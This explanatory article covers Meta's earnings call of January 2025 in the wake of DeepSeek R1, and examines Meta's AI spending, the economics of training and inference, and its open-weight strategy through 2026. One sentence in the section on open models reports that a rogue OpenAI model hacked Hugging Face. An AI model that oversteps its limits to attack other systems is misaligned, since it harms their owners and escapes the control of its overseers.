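# Meta's earnings call of January 29, 2025, and the DeepSeek shock

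## The call and the days before it

On January 29, 2025, Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, presented its results for the last quarter of 2024 to investors. On January 20, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released R1, a language model that rivalled the best American ones and, by the company's own account, cost far less to build. Investors sold off technology shares in response on January 27. On the call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, defended his plans to keep spending heavily on computing and to keep giving away Meta's Llama language models. He also said he expected that in 2025 it would become possible to build an AI agent with the skill of a good mid-level software engineer.

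An earnings call is a public conference call in which a listed company's executives present quarterly results and take questions from financial analysts. The speakers for Meta were Zuckerberg, finance chief Susan Li, and Kenneth Dorell, the director of investor relations. The call was webcast publicly, and Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) is the full transcript.

Before Zuckerberg spoke, Dorell cautioned that the remarks would include "forward-looking statements", that actual results might differ materially, and that Meta took on no duty to correct a forecast later. Companies do this because shareholders who lose money on an optimistic forecast can sue, and US securities law gives a forecast more protection if the company labels it as one and names what could make it wrong. The caution covers everything Zuckerberg predicted that afternoon, so his forecasts are best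 read as what he expected and what he wanted investors to expect, not as promises.

### Some terms

Much of the argument about DeepSeek concerns what computing costs and what companies use it for. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which for Meta are mainly servers, data centers and networks. Meta's capex figure also includes principal payments on finance leases. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex.

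AI servers do two broad kinds of work, pre-training and inference. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. A company pays for this stage once per model. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and its total cost grows with use.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before it answers, so each answer takes more inference computing. According to the Vector Institute's *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek started from V3-base, a model it had already pre-trained, and put it through four more stages that added to the pre-training rather than replacing it. The engineers first trained the model on a starter set of reasoning examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Next,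 they had the model produce more reasoning and trained it on the better samples. They finished with a second round of reinforcement learning to bring the answers closer to what people prefer.

Llama and R1 are both open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and run the models. Zuckerberg calls such models "open source", though that term can also imply access to the training code and data. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT License, which allows commercial use, and explicitly invited distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

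### Nine days in January

DeepSeek, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on Monday, January 20, along with a technical report and six smaller models distilled from R1. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

American companies were meanwhile announcing ever larger building plans. That same week, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other partners unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data center project with White House backing. On Friday, January 24, Zuckerberg announced on Facebook that Meta would build a data center big enough to cover a significant part of Manhattan and would have more than 1.3 million GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by the end of the year (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). He put the 2025 budget at $60 billion to $65 billion. Meta had therefore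 publicly committed to this spending before the market began to doubt that anyone needed so many chips, and this was the first earnings call on which Zuckerberg had to justify the figure.

R1 had apparently caused some alarm inside Meta. On Sunday the technology news site The Information reported that the company had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek's work, as relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*. Two of the teams were to find out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, so that Meta could do the same with Llama. A third was to work out what data DeepSeek had trained on, and the fourth was to consider restructuring Llama to resemble DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the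 next version of Llama.

All of this comes from anonymous employees, and the description of the teams' purposes seems to come from just one. Meta's spokesperson did not address the war rooms and said the company regularly evaluates competitors' models. Still, Zuckerberg's remarks on the call make the report easier to believe. He said DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to implement in its systems, which is roughly what two of the four teams were reportedly meant to do.

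The sell-off came on Monday, January 27, a week after the release. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell just under 17% and lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%.

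Other losses suggest what investors feared. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that in mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom was down more than 19% and Oracle roughly 15%, while the power companies Constellation Energy and Vistra were down 20% and more than 25%, respectively. Electricity suppliers have little stake in whose model is best, so the size of their losses makes most sense if investors suddenly expected fewer or smaller data centers. Dan Ives, a Wedbush Securities analyst well known for his optimism about technology shares, disagreed with the sell-off. He told clients that a competitive consumer model was a long way from matching the infrastructure American companies had built, and that the fall was a chance to buy.

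The damage outside AI was slight. The Milwaukee Independent reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 0.7% and that most US stocks rose. Meta hit a record high on the day of the rout, according to TelecomLive's *Meta Platforms, Microsoft show AI spending can be double-edged sword*. Although Meta had just announced a huge order for computing, it buys chips rather than selling them, so cheaper AI could lower its costs. Its models were also open, like DeepSeek's.

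On Tuesday Nvidia climbed 8.8%, recovering a little over two fifths of Monday's loss, according to figures in Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). When Nvidia dropped 9.26% on November 5, 2026, Sen (2026), in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*, compared the drop with the DeepSeek shock. Nvidia's record for the largest one-day dollar loss also seems to have stood that autumn, since Mones (2026), in *Google Parent Alphabet Loses About $500 Billion in a Day*, ranked Alphabet's loss of October 29 as the second-largest.

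### The quarter's results

Meta had very good results to report on the call. The table shows the main figures from Meta (2025) in billions of dollars, with the change from a year earlier in brackets.

| | Fourth quarter 2024 | Full year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 48.4 (+21%) | 164.5 (+22%) |
| Operating income | 23.4 (+43%) | 69.4 (+48%) |
| Operating margin | 48% (from 41%) | 42% (from 35%) |
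| Net income | 20.8 (+49%) | 62.4 (+59%) |
| Capex | 14.8 (+88%) | 39.2 (+40%) |
| Free cash flow | 13.2 (+14%) | 52.1 (+21%) |

Meta nearly doubled its quarterly capex and still had more cash left over than a year before. Its operations generated $91.3 billion of cash in 2024, about $26 billion more than the top of its 2025 capex range. It also held $77.8 billion in cash and securities against $28.8 billion of long-term debt. Advertising supplied about 97% of the quarter's revenue, so the money for AI came almost entirely from an already profitable business. That business also covered a $5.0 billion quarterly loss at Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses.

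Meta released $1.55 billion that it had set aside for legal proceedings, which lowered its reported costs for the quarter. Without that release, the operating margin would have been about 45%, which is still very high.

Meta forecast revenue of $39.5 billion to $41.8 billion for the first quarter of 2025. The midpoint was about $1 billion below what analysts expected.

### How the call ran

After Dorell's caution, Zuckerberg gave a prepared statement and Li presented the figures and the outlook. The operator then opened the line to analysts.

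Zuckerberg's statement was mostly forecasts for 2025. He said he had been warning his teams of an intense year, because they had "about 48 weeks" to get on the trajectory they wanted. That was the time left in the calendar year, as December 31 was exactly 48 weeks away. He did not tie the figure to a technical deadline.

Some of Zuckerberg's forecasts were definite enough to check later, including his prediction about the engineering agent. He expected a personalized AI assistant to reach more than a billion people during the year, and he thought it would be Meta AI, the chatbot in Meta's apps, which Li said had more than 700 million monthly users. Llama 4 was in training, and he thought Llama could become the most advanced and widely used family of models. Meta was also to bring almost a gigawatt of computing capacity online. Other forecasts were about when he would know more. He expected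 to learn in 2025 whether AI glasses were on their way to hundreds of millions of buyers or in for "a longer grind", and to know much more by December about the prospects of Horizon, Meta's virtual world.

When Zuckerberg called 2025 "pivotal", he was talking about the metaverse, his term for the virtual spaces that people enter through headsets and other devices. About AI, he said that the year would "set the course for the future". He said this at the end of his remarks on the engineering agent, where he argued that whichever company built one first could use it to advance its own AI research.

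Zuckerberg also predicted a new relationship with governments and praised an American administration that "prioritizes American technology winning". The same day, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned DeepSeek in their prepared remarks. It came up when they took questions from eight analysts. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how Meta's views on open source and competition were evolving, and whether the approach could lower the cost of AI. He did not name DeepSeek, but Zuckerberg brought it up towards the end of his answer as a reason for wanting the world's open standard to be American.

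Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Meta and its investment needs over several years would be affected if DeepSeek and others could build on Llama to train models faster and more cheaply. Zuckerberg replied that it was probably too early for a strong opinion, but explained why he would still bet on building.

Nobody on the call discussed the risks of advanced AI, and no analyst asked about misuse, safety testing or loss of control. The word "safety" occurs once in Meta's transcript, when Li assured investors that the company's commitment to "brand safety" was unchanged. Brand safety means keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser. The subject came up because Justin Post of Bank of America had asked about Meta's decision to drop fact-checking. In the written caution released with its results, Meta listed its AI initiatives among the things that could upset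 its forecasts, but as a commercial risk, in the same clause as the metaverse.

Earnings calls are for investors, so the silence is weak evidence about what Meta's researchers were doing elsewhere. It is still striking, because on the same call the chief executive predicted a machine that could speed up AI research and might be "one of the most important innovations in history".

Meta's shares had closed at $676.49 before the call, and the weak sales forecast weighed on them at first. They then rose by as much as 4.5% in after-hours trading, which Griffin (2025), in *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts 'really big year' in AI*, attributed to Zuckerberg's remarks. Later that evening, SiliconANGLE's *Meta crushes Wall Street's profit targets as Zuckerberg dismisses DeepSeek threat* (2025) reported a gain of a little over 2%. But Jeremy Goldman of the research firm Emarketer wrote that DeepSeek's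 model could make Meta's AI spending look "bloated, not visionary".

*Meta adds $235 billion of value in longest winning streak ever* (Patnaik, 2025) reported that by February 4 the shares were heading for a twelfth straight daily gain, their longest run ever. Eight of the twelve sessions were over before the call began, so the call deserves little credit for the run. *Meta rally makes history as it goes on offensive with AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) offered a better explanation for part of it: investors had taken DeepSeek's success as a validation of open models, and so of Llama.

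## Cheap training and the case for heavy spending

Investors who sold on January 27 were comparing two figures that cover different things. DeepSeek had apparently trained a leading model for less than $6 million, while Meta planned to spend more than $60 billion in a single year. DeepSeek's figure covers only the computing for one training run and leaves out salaries, data, earlier models and failed experiments. Meta's figure is capex, which pays for years of computing and for much besides training.

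### What DeepSeek's figure covers

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which appeared the month before R1, and covers V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
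| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the $2 is a hypothetical rental price. Pre-training took just under two months. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI. Buying the cluster would therefore have cost several times as much as the run.

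DeepSeek acknowledged that the figure left out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also excludes the training of an R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to help train V3.

The number is believable for what it measures. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes each step of training much cheaper. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

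6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give a similar figure of 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. So V3 was cheap because of how DeepSeek designed it, and it still fits the known relationship between a model's size, its training data and the computing it needs.

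DeepSeek disclosed R1's own training cost only in September 2025, in a peer-reviewed paper on the model in *Nature*. It was $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made for the Chinese market. At $2 per chip per hour, $294,000 pays for about twelve days of training.

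Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its total cost. Estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of the same name, describes some of the work that such figures leave out. For one stage of post-training, the institute's engineers tested four learning rates (settings for how much each training step changes the model) in parallel, using 256 GPUs for each, for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's post-training, although Olmo 3 is a far smaller model.

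Capital spending is on a much larger scale than training costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, and Zuckerberg planned to bring almost a gigawatt online in 2025. Li said on the call that Meta expected to keep its servers for about five and a half years. A two-month training run takes up about 3% of that time, so whether the spending makes sense depends mostly on how Meta uses the servers for the other 97%.

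### Zuckerberg's answer

Zuckerberg addressed this in his reply to Douglas Anmuth, the JPMorgan analyst who had asked what cheaper training meant for Meta's investment over several years. He was thinking aloud and hedged a good deal, but his answer in Meta's transcript contains a fairly complete argument.

He began by treating DeepSeek's methods as something Meta could copy. He said that every new company that launches a model brings some advances that the rest of the field learns from. If so, DeepSeek's methods would lower Meta's costs too, which was plausible because DeepSeek had published enough detail about them. But Meta's own advances also spread to rivals, so this premise gives no reason to expect that spending more would give Meta a lasting lead.

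Next he said that computing was shifting from pre-training to inference. Before DeepSeek's release, Meta and other labs already thought that pre-training would probably not take the largest share of computing. Li's details fit this only partly, since she named large training clusters among the reasons spending on data centers and networks would grow.

Zuckerberg argued that the shift would not reduce the need for computing, because a model can now use more of it at inference to give better answers. This is probably his best premise. R1 works this way, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes more computing for both training and inference as what fundamentally allows AI to advance.

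But R1 also made this kind of answer cheap. Reasoning models had sold for 10 to 80 times as much per token as other models, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Within two quarters the ratio fell from 83 to 0.51, largely because of R1. A company that pays to produce better answers may therefore soon be unable to charge extra for them.

Zuckerberg then discussed the number of people Meta serves, which drives the cost of inference but not of pre-training. Meta was putting AI into its feeds and advertising as well as its chatbot, and it would have to pay to serve billions of people however cheap training became.

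Zuckerberg also said that Meta's strong business model could pay for the extra computing needed for better answers, so it could offer a better service than companies that could not sustain the cost. This looks like the weakest step in his argument because it depends on rivals running short of money, and so far the leading ones have not. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

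Together, these points make a good case that cheap pre-training would not by itself shrink Meta's need for computing. Zuckerberg drew a stronger conclusion, that investing "very heavily" in infrastructure would be a strategic advantage over time. He admitted that Meta might "learn otherwise at some point" but thought it "way too early to call that". He called his view a bet and said he was not sure of the net effect of these trends.

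Li expected most of the 2025 capex to go to the core business, meaning the existing apps and their advertising, though she warned that the split was hard to measure because Meta can move servers between uses. If she was right, DeepSeek's savings on language models applied directly to less than half of the budget.

Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked about capital intensity (capex relative to revenue). Li replied that it was too early to know the level at which it would settle, and that this would depend on how efficient models and chips became, how much people used Meta's AI products, and what revenue or savings came from them.

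### A worked example

Zuckerberg gave no figures for what an answer costs. The example below takes Meta AI's 700 million monthly users from the call, but its other inputs are invented.

Monthly bill = users × requests per user × cost per request

Suppose that each user makes 30 requests a month and that each request costs a tenth of a cent. Serving all users would then cost 700 million × 30 × $0.001, or $21 million a month, nearly four times the $5.6 million cost of the V3 training run. Over a year, making that training run free would reduce the combined cost of training and serving by only about 2%.

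Suppose a DeepSeek-style advance cuts the cost of computing an answer tenfold. The bill drops to $2.1 million. If Meta then uses ten times as much computing for each answer, the bill goes back to $21 million. Users get better answers, and Meta needs as many chips as before.

A bill of $21 million a month is $252 million a year, only about 0.4% of the $60 billion at the bottom of Meta's capex range. An assistant would justify a large part of that budget only if people used it far more or each request took far more computing.

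Zuckerberg told Ross Sandler of Barclays that he expected people would soon give an AI system a whole task, such as writing an app, and let it use as much computing power as they wanted.

### Does cheaper AI mean more spending?

In the example, the bill stays level because computing per answer grows exactly as fast as the unit cost of computing falls, which isn't guaranteed. Total spending rises only if use, meaning the number of requests multiplied by the computing each one takes, grows faster than cost falls. Such a rise occurs for some goods but not others, and is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

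Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it had fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that held the quality of its answers fixed would have to serve 13 times as many each year as the year before to keep its bill from falling.

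One of their examples starts two days after Meta's call. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and other methods show much slower price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved annually. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, since the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score can fall much faster than prices across the market.

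Zhu's most useful result for Zuckerberg's argument is that the data do not establish a decline in the cost of a completed task. Tokens got cheaper, but reasoning models used many more of them. Roughly the same thing happens in the worked example when the savings go toward longer thinking.

It is uncertain whether buyers will keep taking up cheaper computing at this pace. Phillips reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (October 2026) that token prices had tumbled in recent months, raising doubts about the "supposedly bottomless demand" behind the boom. The fall in prices would be good news for Meta if suppliers have become more efficient, but not if they have more capacity than customers want.

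### What Meta has spent since

Meta did not slow its spending. The annual figures below come from the results it published in January (Meta, 2026), the second-quarter figures from those it published in July (Meta, 2026), and the third-quarter figures from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
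| Revenue | 164.5 | 201.0 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Capex | 39.2 | 72.2 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Capex as share of revenue | 24% | 36% | 51% | 54% |
| Free cash flow | 52.1 | 43.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's capex for 2025 was about $7 billion above the top of the range Li gave on the call. For 2026, Meta first forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, then raised the bottom of the range three times. By October the forecast was $135 billion to $145 billion.

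Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so that range implies spending of at least $49 billion in the last quarter. Its operations brought in $36.2 billion of cash in the last quarter of 2025. Unless that figure has grown a great deal, free cash flow will become much more negative.

Meta also took a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to settle with state attorneys general over young people's safety. Its operating margin fell to 20%, from 40% a year earlier, and would have been about 35% without the charge. The rise in capex, rather than the settlement, explains the negative free cash flow. Capex was $15.5 billion higher than a year earlier, which is more than the $12.7 billion drop in free cash flow.

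Meta can still afford its heavy spending, though less comfortably than on the day of the call. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. The company bought back $26.3 billion of its own shares in 2025, but none in the last quarter of that year or the first half of 2026. But it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities in June 2026, more than its long-term debt.

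Investors' fear that cheap models would reduce infrastructure spending has also proved wrong so far. Gerut cites a forecast from S&P Global's Visible Alpha that capital spending on technology infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026.

These totals don't prove that Zuckerberg was right about demand. When Meta raised its 2026 forecast in the spring, it attributed the increase to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data center costs for capacity in later years (Meta, 2026). Higher component prices raise spending even if usage doesn't grow, and the capacity for later years is meant for demand that has yet to appear.

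Meta's spending also did not quickly give it the best model. Meta did not release its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, until October 2026. Anthropic's models are among the strongest available, but its quarterly spending on computing was less than a third of Meta's capex. The comparison is rough, because Meta's capex also pays for its apps and for equipment that lasts for years. Still, a company can outspend a rival on infrastructure and remain behind it.

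The best evidence for the spending comes from Meta's advertising business, where Zuckerberg had told investors to look for it in 2025. Advertising revenue grew 27% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 21% in the last quarter of 2024. Better AI for choosing and placing ads may well be part of the reason, but Meta's accounts do not show how much of the growth came from AI and how much from a strong advertising market.

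### The billion users

Zuckerberg forecast that Meta AI would reach more than a billion people in 2025. By Meta's own count, the assistant had passed a billion monthly users by the earnings call of October 29, 2025, according to StatementDog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

A monthly count is a weak measure of how much people rely on the assistant, since it includes anyone who asked a single question that month. Meta also had the unusual advantage of being able to put the assistant in front of the more than three billion people who used its apps every day. Zuckerberg said on the January call that hundreds of millions used it because it was easy to discover there.

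He had also said that a service of this size usually develops "a durable long-term advantage". Less than two years is too short to tell whether an advantage is durable, but there is little sign of one yet. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's apps earned $59.4 billion from advertising and only $1.0 billion from everything else, which includes business messaging on WhatsApp and any direct income from AI. Zuckerberg had warned that Meta usually builds a product to a huge scale before trying to make money from it, so low revenue does not show that the plan has failed.

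A more basic reason for doubt is that people stay on Facebook or WhatsApp largely because their friends are there, and they have no such reason to stay with an assistant. Meta hoped that personalization would keep them, as the assistant remembered more about each user. That might work, but DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads within a week of R1's release, so an assistant's popularity clearly does not stop people from trying another.

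## Open models and an American standard

Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI and giving away the models it trained. When Sheridan, the Goldman Sachs analyst, asked about this, Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason as well as the national one about an American standard. He said Llama would become cheaper for Meta to run if many companies used it.

### How open Llama was

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, counts software as open source only if anyone may use, change and share it for any purpose. For AI, it also requires developers to describe their training data well enough for others to build an equivalent system. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) met the data requirement.

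Llama's licence was also less open than R1's. Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it banned a list of uses. DeepSeek put neither restriction on R1. The user limit was aimed at Meta's largest rivals and mattered little to most developers, since hardly any company has that many users.

### The comparison with servers

Zuckerberg based his commercial argument on the Open Compute Project, through which Meta has shared designs for servers and data centers since 2011. He said Meta was not the first to build such systems, so it gained little by keeping its designs secret. After Meta shared them, he said, other companies adopted and improved the designs, and suppliers standardized on them, which lowered prices for everyone. He expected chipmakers and developer platforms to tune their products to Llama in the same way, and Meta to benefit from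 some of that work. He gave no figures for the savings in either case.

Zuckerberg had good reason to say that Meta had little to lose. Meta sells advertising, so giving away a model did not mean giving away its product. It also wanted to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", as Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 essay quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose because they sell access to their models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described the fear that cheap open models would turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for those companies' margins. A company that mostly uses AI in its own apps would welcome that change.

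But a developer can often change models in minutes, while a company that builds a data center around one server design will keep it for years. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying the Chinese start-up Moonshot's model on the day it launched in October 2026 by giving an existing tool a new web address, access key and model name.

Llama lost users easily. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. Llama's share of the text processed by the ten most used open models there peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, the month of the call, and was zero a year later. Because the data cover only the top ten each month, some use of Llama probably continued, but not much.

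Suppliers also had little reason to tune their products to Llama alone. The popular program llama.cpp, which a developer wrote to run the first Llama, now runs Qwen, DeepSeek and many other models. When a chipmaker speeds up a program like this, all of those models run faster, and any company that runs them saves money, whether or not it released one. So Zuckerberg was probably right that open models would become cheaper to run, but this is a weak reason for Meta to pay for training one.

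Some companies that do sell models also have reasons to publish the weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computers. Meta therefore faced more competition to supply the favourite open model than the server analogy suggested.

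### One standard, and whose

Zuckerberg's national argument assumes that there is "going to be an open source standard globally". Developers do tend to favor one family of models at a time. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. After ChatGPT's release, the French company Mistral led in downloads. Llama 3 gave the United States the lead in 2024, and Chinese models took it in the summer of 2025. In each period, one region accounted for more than half of all downloads.

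Most of the Chinese growth came from Qwen, Alibaba's model family. By March 2026, developers had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Llama models 476 million times. Llama was the base for 44% of new model adaptations in August 2024 but 11% in February 2026, when Qwen's share was 69%.

Something like a standard exists, but the lead changed twice in under three years, and who leads depends on how use is measured. Hugging Face counts every automated request for a file as a download, and about three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi were ahead in January 2026, with 31% and 27% of the text processed. The most durable standard may be the request format that let Willison switch models so quickly, which came from OpenAI, a company that keeps its best models closed.

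Zuckerberg did not explain on the call what the United States would gain from an American standard. He gave some reasons in August 2026 in a Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he wrote that the leading AI systems should "encode our values", help the American economy and strengthen national security. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argued in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the models developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, so they, like Meta, have a stake in the matter.

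The comparison with infrastructure is limited because the owner of a phone network can raise prices, listen in or cut a customer off, while a company that publishes weights gives up that power over every copy. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which then used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Hugging Face did not need the Chinese developer's cooperation. The developer of an open model keeps some influence, since it decides how the model treats sensitive subjects and whether to release a better version next year. That influence is a reason to want good American models, though it doesn't require everyone to use them.

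Zuckerberg also said that DeepSeek's success had "only strengthened our conviction". If the world is about to settle on one open standard, a strong Chinese candidate makes an American one more urgent, but it doesn't make Llama more likely to win. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open model had already overtaken the best American one in December 2024, the month before the call. They also found that two later American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had been adopted at roughly 17 to 20 times the target rate for models of their size. So American open models can still win users, but those models need not come from Meta.

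### What rivals gain

Anmuth, the JPMorgan analyst, had suggested that rivals might build on Llama, which was awkward for the national argument. DeepSeek used Llama as the base for two of the six smaller models it distilled from R1, and Qwen for the other four, though it did not build R1 itself on Llama. DeepSeek released the improved Llamas in turn, so Meta and everyone else could download them.

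This is what one would expect from the Open Compute analogy, and it is a problem for anyone who wants Llama to preserve an American lead. Meta benefits commercially when outsiders build on its models, but it cannot open them to everyone and also keep Chinese companies out.

Zuckerberg has consistently defended learning from competitors. On the call he was ready to learn from a rival "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not". In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation, and the Trump administration vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that use it to copy American models, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Zuckerberg responded in his essay that "you can learn from anything you can observe". The principle suits Meta, which by then trailed the leading companies and had more to learn from them than they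 did from Meta.

### The objection from misuse

The main safety objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests, block users and withdraw the model. It loses these options once it publishes the weights, and anyone with some skill can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Zuckerberg answered in the 2026 essay that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that if everyone has models that are good at cybersecurity, people will find and fix more flaws, and governments and companies will have far more computing power than criminals. Hugging Face's experience supports him. The argument is plausible for software because one fix can protect millions of machines, though many owners install fixes late.

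He was less convincing about biological and chemical weapons. He noted that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem. He favoured controls on physical materials and faster development of cures, and wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to emerge. But if the first harmful example involves an open model, Meta can't adjust the copies people have already downloaded, and a new strategy will only affect later models.

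### From Llama 4 to Muse

Zuckerberg said on the call that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the first two models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training.

A dispute over Maverick's ranking began almost at once. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta noted in the launch statement reproduced by Willison. LMArena said Meta had customized this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*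 (2025).

That rank makes Maverick look worse than it was, because the scores were close together and some widely used Claude models also ranked low. On an index of standard tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Maverick scored 50 and an updated DeepSeek V3 scored 53, but Maverick was cheaper and used fewer than half as many active parameters. Maverick did badly on long texts, scoring 28.1% on a test of understanding stories of 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

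Meta then became less committed to openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Meta built a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began to favour models that it could keep closed and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that early in 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of one of these models, Muse Spark, citing safety concerns.

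Safety may not have been the only reason. Reuters, in a story carried by the radio station WDEZ, attributed the change of strategy to Llama 4's poor reception. Meta also had less commercial reason to release its models openly once it wanted to sell access to them, because free weights would compete with the paid service.

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in more than a year. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that in Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat two models of similar size, one from Google and one from Alibaba, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

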